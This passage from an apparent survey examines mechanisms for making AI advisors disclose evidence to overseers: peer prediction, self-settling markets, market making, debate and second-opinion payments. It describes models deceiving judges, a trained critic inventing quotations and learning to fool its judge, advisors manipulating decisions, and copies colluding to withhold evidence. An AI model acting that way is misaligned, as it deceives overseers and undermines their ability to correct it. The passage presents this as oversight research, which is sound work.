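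These results come closer to evidence elicitation than any results on ratings, because a text report can contain the evidence itself. The scores tracked quality in ordinary reviews, but no reviewer earned money or tried to raise a score, so the tests don't show whether the scores would still track quality if someone tried to exploit them. Both AI reviewers are also long out of date.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the approach to AI advisors and used the score as a training reward. Several models answer a question. A separate model, here called the predictor, estimates the probability of one advisor's exact answer before and after reading another's. The advisor whose answer it read receives

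ln P(*other answer* | *this answer*) − ln P(*other answer*)

The predictor first sees a few earlier questions with both advisors' answers, so it can learn how their answers relate. Qiu and colleagues then repeat the calculation for every pair of advisors.

In the training experiment, the advisors were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The predictor had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in subjects ranging from mathematics to law. The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. This second step recovered most of the lost accuracy without an answer key. Training on a judge model's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion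 parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also claim that peer prediction resists deception better when the predictor is much weaker than the advisors. In their tests, judges did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the advisors were more than 100 times the predictor's size. They argue that a weak predictor can't answer the question itself and so depends heavily on the advisor's answer, which makes a misleading answer more damaging to its prediction.

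The reverse is more worrying. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for advisors with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the predictor or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the 7-billion-parameter predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no variable are naturally low, and that the correlation between average scores and accuracy by subject is 0.50. But that correlation ranged from about 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

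Size alone doesn't explain which predictors work. In a test that paired honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest version scored higher on 80% of questions when a 360-million-parameter predictor scored a 3-billion-parameter model. The best result, 81%, came from a 7-billion-parameter predictor scoring a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the worst, 44%, came from a 3-billion-parameter predictor scoring a larger model from the same family. An overseer must therefore test its predictor on questions with known answers before relying on it elsewhere, as Qiu and colleagues advise.

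Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays any advisor more. The second result depends on the predictor knowing what strategy the advisors are following. If two inspectors always say "sound" and the predictor knows it, their reports add nothing to its predictions, so they earn nothing. If the predictor assumes they are honest, each earns ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 per report, compared with 0.066 for honesty. Real predictors probably fall between these two cases. With four advisors and a predictor with 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones when at least two advisors were deceptive. A predictor with 360 million parameters did better, though its results were mixed when three advisors were deceptive.

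The proof also assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities. A second theorem relaxes this for large, varied groups, but the group sizes it requires are far from practical. Suppose the advisors and predictors disagree only mildly (the theorem's two limits on variation add up to 2), and the overseer wants to be 95% sure that no advisor can gain more than 0.1 points by lying. A multiple-choice question with four options then requires about 1,500 advisors and as many predictors. Free text of up to a thousand or so characters requires about 1.6 million of each. These figures are for the worst case, and the method did well in experiments with a handful of models, but its support comes from those experiments rather than from the theorem.

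The largest gap for evidence elicitation is that the experiments asked only questions that any of the models might answer from general knowledge. The deceptive models gave false answers, but no experiment gave an advisor a private document and measured how much its score fell when it left something out. In theory, the score would fall only as much as the missing part would have helped to predict the other advisors' answers, which could be not at all if the document was truly private. Scoring the exact wording of long answers could make this worse, since one important fact may take up a single sentence in a thousand words.

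### Markets that settle themselves

A peer is a better stand-in for the truth if the overseer chooses one who knows more. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) does this with a market scoring rule that uses the market's last forecast in place of the outcome.

1. Advisors arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and each report a new forecast once.
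2. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability.
3. The last *k* advisors receive a flat fee.
4. Each of the others is paid for how far they moved the forecast towards the last one.

If an advisor changes the forecast of "yes" from *old* to *new*, and the last forecast is *r*, the payment is

*a* × [ *r* ln(*new*/*old*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *new*)/(1 − *old*)) ]

At $100 a point, an advisor who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 earns $33.14 if the market's final forecast is 0.9 and loses $50.04 if it is 0.3. If the advisor is honest and later advisors believe it, it expects the final forecast to equal its own on average. It therefore expects to earn $19.27, the same as in a market that pays on the real outcome.

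The random close keeps advisors from knowing whether they are among the last few, who collect the flat fee whatever they report. The gap of *k* advisors deals with a different problem, that an advisor can influence the forecast that determines its pay. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 0.5 and the first advisor's evidence will move it to either 0.49 or 0.99. If the first advisor's true belief is 0.49, an honest report earns about two cents at $100 a point. But if it claims 0.99, the next advisor, who knows almost nothing, will believe it and repeat roughly the same number, which earns the first advisor about $64.

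The lie has little effect on the last forecast if enough independent evidence comes between them. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for the amount needed. If every advisor has an independent reading that is right 80% of the time, six later reports are enough to make honesty strictly best. An overseer who wants 20 advisors on average would close the market with probability 5% after each report, and each advisor would have a 26% chance of receiving the flat fee. If the later advisors' evidence is very weak, as in the example, the overseer needs far more than six later reports.

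Honest reporting is then an equilibrium if, among other assumptions, the advisors' evidence is independent given the true answer. The coins that must differ violate this assumption, as do copies of one model that have read the same report.

Other equilibria remain, including one in which everyone repeats the same number. Nobody then improves on the previous forecast and nearly everyone earns zero, so this is less tempting than the constant answers in ordinary peer prediction. But if the first advisor moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.99 and everyone else repeats 0.99, the first advisor earns about $64 whether or not the answer is right. A single operator with enough copies of an AI system could collect this money without doing any research.

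The overseer also has to avoid scoring each advisor against the forecast made a fixed number of turns later. That rule would pay advisors sooner, but if the number is even, they can alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1. Each forecast then completely reverses the previous one and exactly matches the one that determines its advisor's pay. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this equilibrium pays every advisor an infinite amount. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast rules it out and limits how much the overseer pays in total.

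In 2023 Srinivasan and colleagues called for tests of the mechanism with real participants. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier study of *reciprocal scoring* by Karger and others, which randomly assigned 1,284 people to flat pay, a proper scoring rule, or payment for predicting superforecasters' forecasts. The group paid to predict superforecasters was significantly more accurate than the group on flat pay. It was not significantly less accurate than the group with a proper scoring rule, and it spent as much time and consulted as many sources. But the participants probably trusted the superforecasters to know better than they did. Lehmann, who reviews this work, doubts that experts would reveal private information that the people they are predicting are unlikely to have.

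### Adding rationales to a self-settling market

A self-settling market collects only forecasts, so it gives advisors no reason to show their evidence. The overseer could try to fix this by running the deliberation mechanism, which ignores forecasts that lack a rationale, and scoring each advisor against the overseer's last forecast instead of the outcome.

Overselling lowers an advisor's average pay when the outcome decides the payment, but can raise it when the last forecast does. Take an advisor who believes the probability is 0.8 but persuades the overseer to move from 0.5 to 0.95. At $100 a point, that advisor earns $49.46 if the overseer is still at 0.95 at the close, compared with an average of $19.27 for honesty. Under this rule, inventing a phone call to a ship's captain is profitable if no later advisor can contradict it.

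Later rationales can correct such claims, and may do so sooner than bare forecasts because they carry more detail. But the proof for self-settling markets requires advisors' evidence to be independent given the answer, so it doesn't cover cases where the evidence partly overlaps, which is where rationales are most useful. An overseer who combines rationales with these markets would do well to settle a random share of questions by a trusted investigation, so that no advisor can rely on persuasion alone.

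### Peers who have money on the answer

An overseer might also want peers to check each other's evidence. Hossain and colleagues rejected peer prediction for this in their evidence market because its guarantees don't fully hold when the same people trade and verify. Those guarantees assume, as Lehmann notes, that respondents don't care what the overseer does with their reports, whereas traders care a great deal.

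The earlier trader with 200 shares in model A loses about $1 for each accepted test question that favours B. If the platform asks traders whether each question is valid and pays for their reports by peer prediction at $1 a point, a trader as accurate as the factory inspectors earns 27 cents more by being honest than by lying. That is less than the $1 loss, so the trader rejects the question. A rate above $3.69 a point would make honesty more profitable for this trader, but a trader with 2,000 shares would need a rate more than ten times as high. Traders can also buy more shares after the platform has set the rate.

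The other verifiers may not be much of a check either. Everyone who holds shares in A has the same reason to reject the question and can guess that the others will reject it too. Like the painted lobby, their shares give them a cue they can agree on without reading the evidence. Peer prediction then pays them for matching each other, on top of what they save on their shares.

The overseer can avoid this by choosing verifiers who have no position and can't take one. It has to know who they are, because a trader with a second account could otherwise verify its own evidence. If the verifiers are AIs, it would also have to know who runs them, since an operator with shares in A could instruct every copy to reject the same documents.

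## Paying a second AI system to find what the first left out

An overseer can't fine an advisor for leaving out a fact the overseer has never heard of. But a second AI system may know the same fact, and the overseer can pay it to point out the omission. This gives the first advisor a reason to mention the fact from the start. Peer prediction also uses a second advisor, but only to compare reports. In the schemes in this section, the second advisor earns money by changing the overseer's mind, so most of them work even if nobody learns the true answer.

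### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training two AI systems against each other. The first predicts what the overseer will believe after hearing everything relevant, and the second tries to upset that prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the training works as follows:

1. The first system predicts the probability that the overseer will eventually give to "yes".
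2. The second system writes a message containing an argument or a piece of evidence.
3. The first system reads the message and predicts again. The second system earns the size of the change.
4. They repeat this until the prediction stops moving. The overseer, having read all the messages, states a probability, and each of the first system's predictions earns a log score with that probability in place of the outcome.

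Suppose the manufacturer asks whether the parts will arrive by Friday, and the first system predicts that the manufacturer will settle on 0.8. The second system presents an email about a broken crane at the port. The prediction falls to 0.3, and the second system earns 0.5. It then presents an invoice showing that the crane is fixed, the prediction rises to 0.7, and it earns another 0.4. If nothing else moves the prediction and the manufacturer settles on 0.7, the first system would have scored best by predicting 0.7 from the start.

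Hubinger compares the first system to a market price and the second to a trader who can influence the event being traded. Such a trader profits whenever some available action would move the price, so a stable price suggests that no such action is available. Likewise, a stable prediction should be one that no further argument can change.

The second system earns less if it holds back a fact that would move the prediction. But a system that plans ahead might release its evidence in small pieces. If one fact would move the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 and another would move it back to 0.5, showing both together earns nothing, while showing them in turn earns 0.6. Hubinger notes that Paul Christiano had rejected a similar idea, Katja Grace's proposal to pay a liar for changing your mind, because the liar would split the information into tiny parts. Hubinger proposes training the second system to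 optimize only for its current message, which is called myopia. Market making depends on myopia, and nobody has shown how to guarantee it.

After training, the overseer keeps the first system and discards the second. This is a drawback for an overseer who wants evidence, because the first system gives only the conclusion the evidence would have led to. Hubinger also describes a version in which the first system predicts the overseer's final answer as written text. The overseer could ask for reasons in that answer, but the system would give the reasons it predicts the overseer would find convincing.

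### Manipulation and stopping

In the comments on Hubinger's proposal, a reader named Ofer pointed out that the second system's first message might persuade the overseer to believe something extreme and to stop reading. The first system's prediction would then be perfectly stable but wrong. Hubinger's general answer to misleading messages is that later ones can correct them. Once the first system expects the correction, the misleading message no longer changes its prediction and so earns no reward. Hubinger would also let the second system question saved copies of the first to expose earlier lies. Neither remedy helps if the overseer has stopped reading. Ofer added that debate has the same weakness, and Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might remain more convincing than the truth even after every counterargument.

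Another commenter asked what happens when a question takes longer to settle than any question in training. For example, an educated person in 1690 would have needed centuries of argument to settle whether liberal democracy is a good idea. If training always stops after a fixed number of messages, the system learns to predict whatever the overseer thinks at that point. Hubinger would stop only when the prediction stops changing, but says nobody can tell how the trained system would treat a question that takes longer than any it has seen.

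The prediction might also never converge to the truth. In one commenter's example, the overseer wants to know how many coins in a large set landed heads, and each message can reveal only one coin. The overseer counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads. With 1,000 coins and ten messages, the estimate must fall between 495 and 505, although the true number typically differs from 500 by about 16.

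More messages would not necessarily solve this. If the second system always revealed every coin, the first would learn to predict the true count immediately, and the second would earn nothing. By revealing a random coin now and then, the second system keeps changing the prediction and continues to earn rewards. Hubinger replied that a myopic system wouldn't account for how its habits affect the first system's earlier predictions. The commenter doubted that training would produce such a system, and the two didn't resolve the disagreement.

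### A test with language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. Two copies of the same model played the two roles. The first gave an answer with its reasoning and a probability, the second argued for the largest possible change, and the first answered again. The exchange ended after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared each model's first and final answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

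On average, the Qwen models' accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. The GPT and Llama models had average gains of 0.7 to 5 points on four of the sets and lost about one point on the fifth, which tests judgements of fairness. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, including 20 of the 45 that didn't involve Qwen.

Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than under debate, although debate sometimes produced the larger improvement over its own starting point. Part of any gain may come from answering several times, since the baseline was a single attempt. The stopping rule was loose, because a model that went from 0.45 to 0.5 to 0.6 counted as settled even though it had changed sides.

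Readers can learn little about hidden evidence from these results. Both copies had the same information, no human took part, and the researchers didn't train the models with the payments Hubinger describes. They also assumed good faith and didn't test deceptive traders.

### How debate differs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In the usual version, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and the one the judge believes wins. An advisor that leaves out an inconvenient fact risks losing if the opponent mentions it.

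Debate can settle some questions with far less reading than market making. Suppose the judge has to find the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. One debater states the total and the sum of each half. If the total is wrong but the two sums add up to it, at least one of those sums must be wrong, and the opponent points to one that is. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and after ten splits only one number is left for the judge to check. In market making, the overseer has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the second system would need roughly a thousand messages.

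Hubinger suggested letting the second system cite the first system's predictions about each half. The commenter who raised the problem replied that the overseer would then be trusting predictions that nobody had checked, and that two wrong predictions could support each other. Circular arguments are also a problem in debate, but there an opponent can point out a short one to the judge.

### Whether debaters bring out missing facts

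The most relevant experiments let the debaters read a passage that the judge can't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that judges in these studies could do better with debate than with a single advisor, a format known as consultancy. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so some of the benefit came from the debaters retrieving evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that when nothing is hidden from the judge, debate doesn't significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly.

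*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in consultancies with human participants, where a single advisor argues to a judge, many of the judge's errors arose because the advisor obscured the relevant evidence. But the studies comparing consultancy with debate made the advisor argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the advisor could choose which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), one of the original studies, cautions that it hasn't shown that debate extracts everything the debaters know. Both debaters might do best by making arguments too complex for the judge to follow.

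A debater can also invent evidence. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models debated questions about images before a judge that couldn't see the images, and the paper warns that an eloquent model can mislead such a judge by describing things that aren't there. The judge also matters, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates.

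The main studies from 2026 test a different kind of omission, in which the judge can see the whole answer but may miss a flaw in it. Elasky and colleagues had one model answer a coding or logic problem and a second model, the critic, agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores on right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no significant difference in the other two.

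The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge was a small OpenAI model. Without a critic, it worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the two sides had said. In the successful pairings, the critic often gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the code would fail.

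Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. A second advisor arguing for the answer didn't improve verdicts as much as the critic did on the coding problems where Elasky and colleagues tried it, so the gain didn't come simply from more text or computation.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used such a critic in training. A model wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and also played the critic, while a weaker model judged. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, its writer earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, the model was slower to learn to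 fool the judge when it trained with the critic.

The critic learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped, which is close to what an overseer wants from a second advisor. But it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the judge was weakened further, the critic routinely invented quotations. When its critiques had no word limit, it won almost every debate through length alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error.

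Unlike an advisor in the deliberation mechanism, this critic loses nothing by moving the judge away from the truth. Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, is one way to reduce pointless objections. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* also recommends letting both debaters propose the same answer. Incentives that are good in theory may still not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that trained debaters settled into uninformative strategies in a game whose theoretical equilibrium is sound.

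### Leaving out a fact by merging outcomes

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) replaces free argument with a more limited kind of report. An advisor can hide a fact without saying anything false if it merges outcomes that the overseer would want to keep apart. For example, "a 25% chance of failure" doesn't reveal whether the failures would be minor or major. Listing every possible outcome separately would give the overseer too much detail, so the advisor has to choose which distinctions to report.

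In one example, a company must decide whether to keep its old software or deploy a new version. The company values the four possible outcomes at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| Outcome | Value | Chance with old software | Chance with new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The company treats merged outcomes as equally likely, so it values "success" at 9.5 and "failure" at 2.5. If two options tie, it keeps the old software. The next table shows how its choice depends on the list it receives.

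| Outcomes the advisor lists | Old software | New software | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Keep |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Keep |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | Deploy |
| One outcome ("something will happen") | 6.00 | 6.00 | Keep |

The company can merge the two kinds of success without harm here. But if it also merges the two kinds of failure, it will deploy the new version, because it will no longer see that most of that version's failures would be major.

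The company could ask its advisor for the simplest list that no further detail would overturn, which in this case has three outcomes. Or it could ask for the simplest list that leads to the same decision as full detail, which here has one outcome because the company's default happens to be right.

### Why one advisor is not enough

Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can reliably make a single advisor give either kind of list. When no detail would change an overseer's decision, the correct report is the one-outcome list, so that list must earn the most. If the advisor gives the same list to an overseer whose decision some detail would change, that overseer still takes the default action and sees only what follows from it. The two cases look identical, so the advisor again earns the most, even though it has hidden something important.

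The three-outcome list has the same problem. Suppose the new software had a 75% chance of exceeding its target and no chance of merely meeting it. The list would still show 75% success, 5% minor failure and 20% major failure, but with full detail the new version would be valued at 7.75, above the old version's 7.60. The company cannot tell from the list which situation it is in.

The theorem requires one payment rule to work for every set of probabilities and every way of making the decision. An overseer who could fully specify their own decision rule might be able to design a payment around it. But few overseers can, and checking the full list themselves would defeat the purpose of having an advisor simplify it.

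### The second-opinion mechanism

Hudson and colleagues show that two advisors can do what one can't. The first advisor gives a list of outcomes. The second may repeat it or split some of the outcomes further. Each list has a simplicity score between 0 and 1, which falls as the list gets longer. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores of the two lists, the first advisor earns

2*s*₁ − *s*₂, minus 4 if the second list changes the overseer's decision

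The second advisor earns the negative of this amount. If it adds detail that doesn't change the decision, *s*₂ falls, so the second advisor loses and the first gains. The penalty of 4 is larger than anything the first advisor could earn by simplifying.

For the software example, suppose a list of *n* outcomes has a simplicity score of 1 − *n*/4.

| First advisor's list | Second advisor's best reply | First advisor earns |
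|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | Repeat it | 0 |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | Repeat it | **0.25** |
| Success, failure | Split "failure" | −3.25 |
| One outcome | Split it into success and failure | −3.00 |

The first advisor does best with the three-outcome list. It loses 3.5 points if it leaves out the difference between minor and major failures, because the second advisor can gain points by adding it back. In every equilibrium, the first advisor gives the simplest list that no further detail would overturn, and the second repeats it. The second advisor then scores −0.25, so an overseer would have to pay a human in that role to take part.

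This rule also works in the example with two private coins, where several earlier schemes failed, as long as both systems know how both coins landed. If the first system hides either coin, the second can reveal it, make the forecast certain and change the decision, so the first does best by showing both. If each system knows only one coin, the second can't expose the first for showing nothing.

### Allowing a rebuttal

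An overseer who only wants the right decision can give the first advisor another turn, in which it may split the second advisor's list further. If *s*₃ is the simplicity of the final list, the first advisor earns

4*s*₁ − 2*s*₂ + *s*₃

The first advisor earns 4 more if the second advisor changed the decision and the first changed it back. It loses 8 if the final decision differs from the one its original list led to. The second advisor's payment is again the negative of the first's.

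Suppose the first advisor in the software example gives the one-outcome list. The second could split that outcome into success and failure, which would lead the company to deploy. But the first would then split "failure", change the company's decision back to "keep" and earn 6.25. So the second advisor does better by staying silent. The first then earns 2.25, compared with the 0.75 it would have earned by starting with the three-outcome list.

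The company therefore makes the right decision without learning anything about the software. That is ideal if reading the evidence takes a lot of time and nothing else depends on it, but it's a poor result for an overseer who has to explain the decision or will need the same facts for a later one. That overseer should use the second-opinion rule, although it also lets advisors leave out details that don't affect the current decision.

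### One system in every role

One AI system can play both advisors if each copy starts with no memory of the other's turn. In the memoryless version of the second-opinion mechanism, the overseer shows a copy the previous list and asks for a new one, which can be simpler, more detailed or completely different. Each copy is rewarded for how much simpler its list is than the previous one. It also gets a bonus if it splits the previous list's outcomes in a way that changes the decision, and a penalty if the next copy does the same to its list. The process ends when a list reappears and no list since its last appearance was simpler or more complex.

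A copy's bonus is 2 plus the simplicity of its own list plus the simplicity of the previous list. The penalty is calculated the same way, but with the next list in place of the previous one. In the software example, a copy that receives "success, failure" and splits "failure" loses 0.25 for the extra detail but gains a bonus of 2.75. A copy that merges the failures again gains 0.25 for simplicity, then loses 2.75 when the next copy splits them.

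The rebuttal mechanism also has a memoryless form. Both are designed as training rewards. During training, the overseer has to respond to many different lists, but an AI model that predicts the overseer's decisions can do some of this work. After successful training, the overseer needs to consult only one copy of the AI, provided that it keeps disclosing evidence when no second opinion follows.

### Experiments with images and software tests

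Hudson and colleagues first tested the memoryless second-opinion reward on images of handwritten digits. A model chose which of an image's 784 pixels to show a judge, which then had to identify the digit. Revealing fewer pixels corresponds to giving a simpler list. After training, the model revealed an average of 34.9 pixels for a single digit, and the judge was right 98.6% of the time. When the model had to make one choice of pixels for two images, it revealed an average of 54.3, and the judge identified both digits correctly 97.2% of the time.

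The researchers then checked whether the model had left out anything that could change the judge's decision by adding up to 32 pixels, each chosen to shift the judge's probabilities as much as possible. Only 41% of the single-digit selections and 18% of the two-digit selections kept the judge's probabilities within the allowed range of 0.25 and also matched its decision on the full image. So most selections were enough for a correct answer but did not meet the theoretical guarantee that no further detail would overturn them.

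The researchers then made training stricter by penalising the model if any of eight follow-up copies changed the decision, instead of averaging the penalty over four. They also counted smaller shifts in the judge's probabilities as changes. Together these steps raised the share of stable single-digit selections to 91%, at 71.5 pixels per selection. An overseer can apparently get more complete disclosure by accepting more to read and by making the second system's check stricter. This is harder when the judge is easy to sway. In tests on smaller images, the share of selections that survived a similar search fell from 78% to 34% when the researchers used a judge they hadn't trained to resist misleading pixels.

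The second set of experiments is closer to practical use. Claude Opus 5 saw two solutions to a short programming problem and wrote tests to help a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, choose the better one. The judge saw the test results but not the code. When simply asked for tests, Opus wrote nearly 14 on average. Insistent requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the judge then chose correctly less often.

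Prompts that described the second-opinion or rebuttal game led to better decisions with fewer tests than the ordinary prompts. With one rebuttal prompt, Opus wrote 2.5 tests on average, and the judge was right 86% of the time. Opus played only the first turn, and no second system checked its work. The experiment shows that a capable model can work out what the rules reward, which is useful for writing prompts, but it doesn't test whether the rules would restrain a model trying to hide a bug.

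The researchers also used the memoryless reward to train eight open models. Six of them then wrote fewer tests. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.2, for example, went from 5.2 tests to 2.5. The smallest model, a Granite with 3 billion parameters, wrote more. Hudson and colleagues describe accuracy as close to flat, since only one model got significantly worse. But on new problems where one solution was clearly better, accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, by 1 to 9 percentage points. That evaluation had only 33 problems, so some of these declines may be chance, but the models may also have learned to drop tests that the judge needed.

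### Forecasts for options not taken

These mechanisms assume that the probabilities of the outcomes are reported honestly. If the advisors supply the probabilities too, the overseer can again score only the forecasts for the option it chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer's remedy is to give the advisor a share of the profits, which requires measuring how well the project went. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) avoids the need for that measure by scoring two advisors against each other.

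Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between two shipping companies. The first delivers on time with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. A single advisor who reports this honestly under the log score has an expected score of −0.693. If the advisor instead claims that the first company's chance is only 0.2, the manufacturer picks the second company. The second company's deliveries are easier to predict, so the advisor's expected score rises to −0.562, which adds $13.08 to its expected pay at $100 a point.

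Under joint scoring, each advisor earns its own score minus the other's. The manufacturer picks the company with the best forecast from either advisor. If one advisor reports 0.2 for the first company and the other honestly reports 0.5, the manufacturer still picks the first company, and the dishonest advisor loses $22.31 on average. An advisor who exaggerates the second company's chance to 0.9 gets that company chosen but loses $119. Steering the manufacturer towards the more predictable company no longer earns an advisor more, because it raises both advisors' scores equally.

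Hudson proves that with two or more advisors who have the same information, the overseer picks the best option in every equilibrium. Only rules in which one advisor's gain is another's loss can achieve this without building the overseer's preferences into the score. In a small simulated environment with eight options, models trained with ordinary scoring learned to influence the choice, and the overseer's results stopped improving early. Models scored jointly became more accurate across all the options, and joint scoring also removed much of the manipulation that models had already learned.

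Forecasts for rejected options are less reliable because an advisor loses nothing by moderately misreporting them, so the manufacturer shouldn't use those forecasts for anything else. The manufacturer can fix this by occasionally choosing at random among the options it would accept, so that it never risks a disastrous one.

Joint scoring alone doesn't reward an advisor for showing evidence, because sharing a private document only helps its rival, as in a forecasting tournament. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov therefore combine joint scoring with the second-opinion payment. The first advisor lists possible outcomes with probabilities. The second either forecasts the same outcomes or proposes a more detailed list, which both then forecast. Each advisor's pay depends on how accurate its forecasts are relative to the other's and on whether the extra detail changed the decision. When the two disagree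 about what to do, the mechanism makes pay depend more heavily on accuracy, so that neither can gain by changing the decision with a false forecast.

### What the second system has to know

The second system can only reveal an omission it knows about. In Hudson and colleagues' experiments, every copy had the same information by design. But if only the first advisor telephoned the ship's captain, the second can't reveal what the captain said. An overseer can reduce this problem by logging every document the first system opens and giving the same documents to the second, but the log has to be complete.

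Using copies of one model involves a trade-off. In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, Young (2026) proves that debate's advantage over a single-model method depends on the debaters knowing different things, and disappears when their training data are identical. This doesn't contradict the case for using copies, which concerns a different problem. A copy is well placed to notice when the first system hides something they both know, but it can't supply a fact that neither has. A different model might supply that fact but overlook what the first is hiding. An overseer worried about both problems could get second opinions from a copy and a different model.

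The second advisor must also be willing to report what the first left out. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that simple debate assumes the two sides oppose each other. Second-opinion payments always add up to zero, so two advisors can't raise their combined pay by colluding, but both may want the company to deploy the new software for some other reason. In the example, a second advisor that says nothing about major failures gives up 3.75 points, or $375 at $100 a point. A separately owned advisor would stay silent only if the deployment were worth more than that to it. If one operator owns both advisors, silence costs the operator nothing overall, so even a small stake in the deployment is enough reason to withhold the evidence. Two copies of a model that both prefer deployment could also withhold it if they care more about the decision than about their own pay.

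Finally, the overseer has to understand the omitted fact once someone points it out. All these schemes reward changing what the overseer believes or decides, so the second system earns nothing for revealing a fact that the overseer can't interpret, and the first can safely leave it out. Hudson and colleagues limit their claim to cases where people only need their attention drawn to what matters. If a line of code that the company couldn't follow made the difference between a minor and a major failure, the second advisor would have to explain a consequence the company cares about, such as lost customer records.

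## What these rewards teach an AI system in training

The proofs in earlier sections describe advisors who work out which report pays best and then make it. An AI system doesn't usually collect or spend payments, so developers turn the payment into a training reward. The system answers many questions, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After training, the system receives no more rewards and acts on the habits it learned.

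If disclosure provably earns the most reward, a designer can predict that training will favour it, but not which habit the advisor will learn. Suppose the manufacturer trains an advisor with the second-opinion rule, under which another copy of the advisor earns points by exposing an omission that would change the decision. The advisor might learn to disclose whatever matters to the decision, or only what the next copy would expose. Both habits earn the same reward throughout training, but when the manufacturer stops asking for second opinions, an advisor that only learned to avoid exposure may stop disclosing.

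Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast using auctions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer hands over the object. The auction takes what bidders want as given and rewards honesty on that one occasion. Training, by contrast, has to shape what the system aims at, so that it also answers honestly when no reward follows.

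### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it as the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, however training has shaped it internally. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the people see a safe diamond, although the AI may know it is gone. Rewarding answers that match the camera image could produce an AI that reports whether the diamond is there, or one that reports whether a viewer would think so.

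"Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. The AI may have sources the person lacks, or it may draw better conclusions from the same ones. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a person who can't interpret the laser data. The person has all the drone's evidence but can't check what the drone reports about an object's size.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

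Friedl and colleagues represent the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. Developers observe only some of these variables, and the training reward can depend only on those. In one example, an AI reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about temperature, but nobody measured sunshine, so the reward for answers about sunshine has to depend on an evaluator's best guess.

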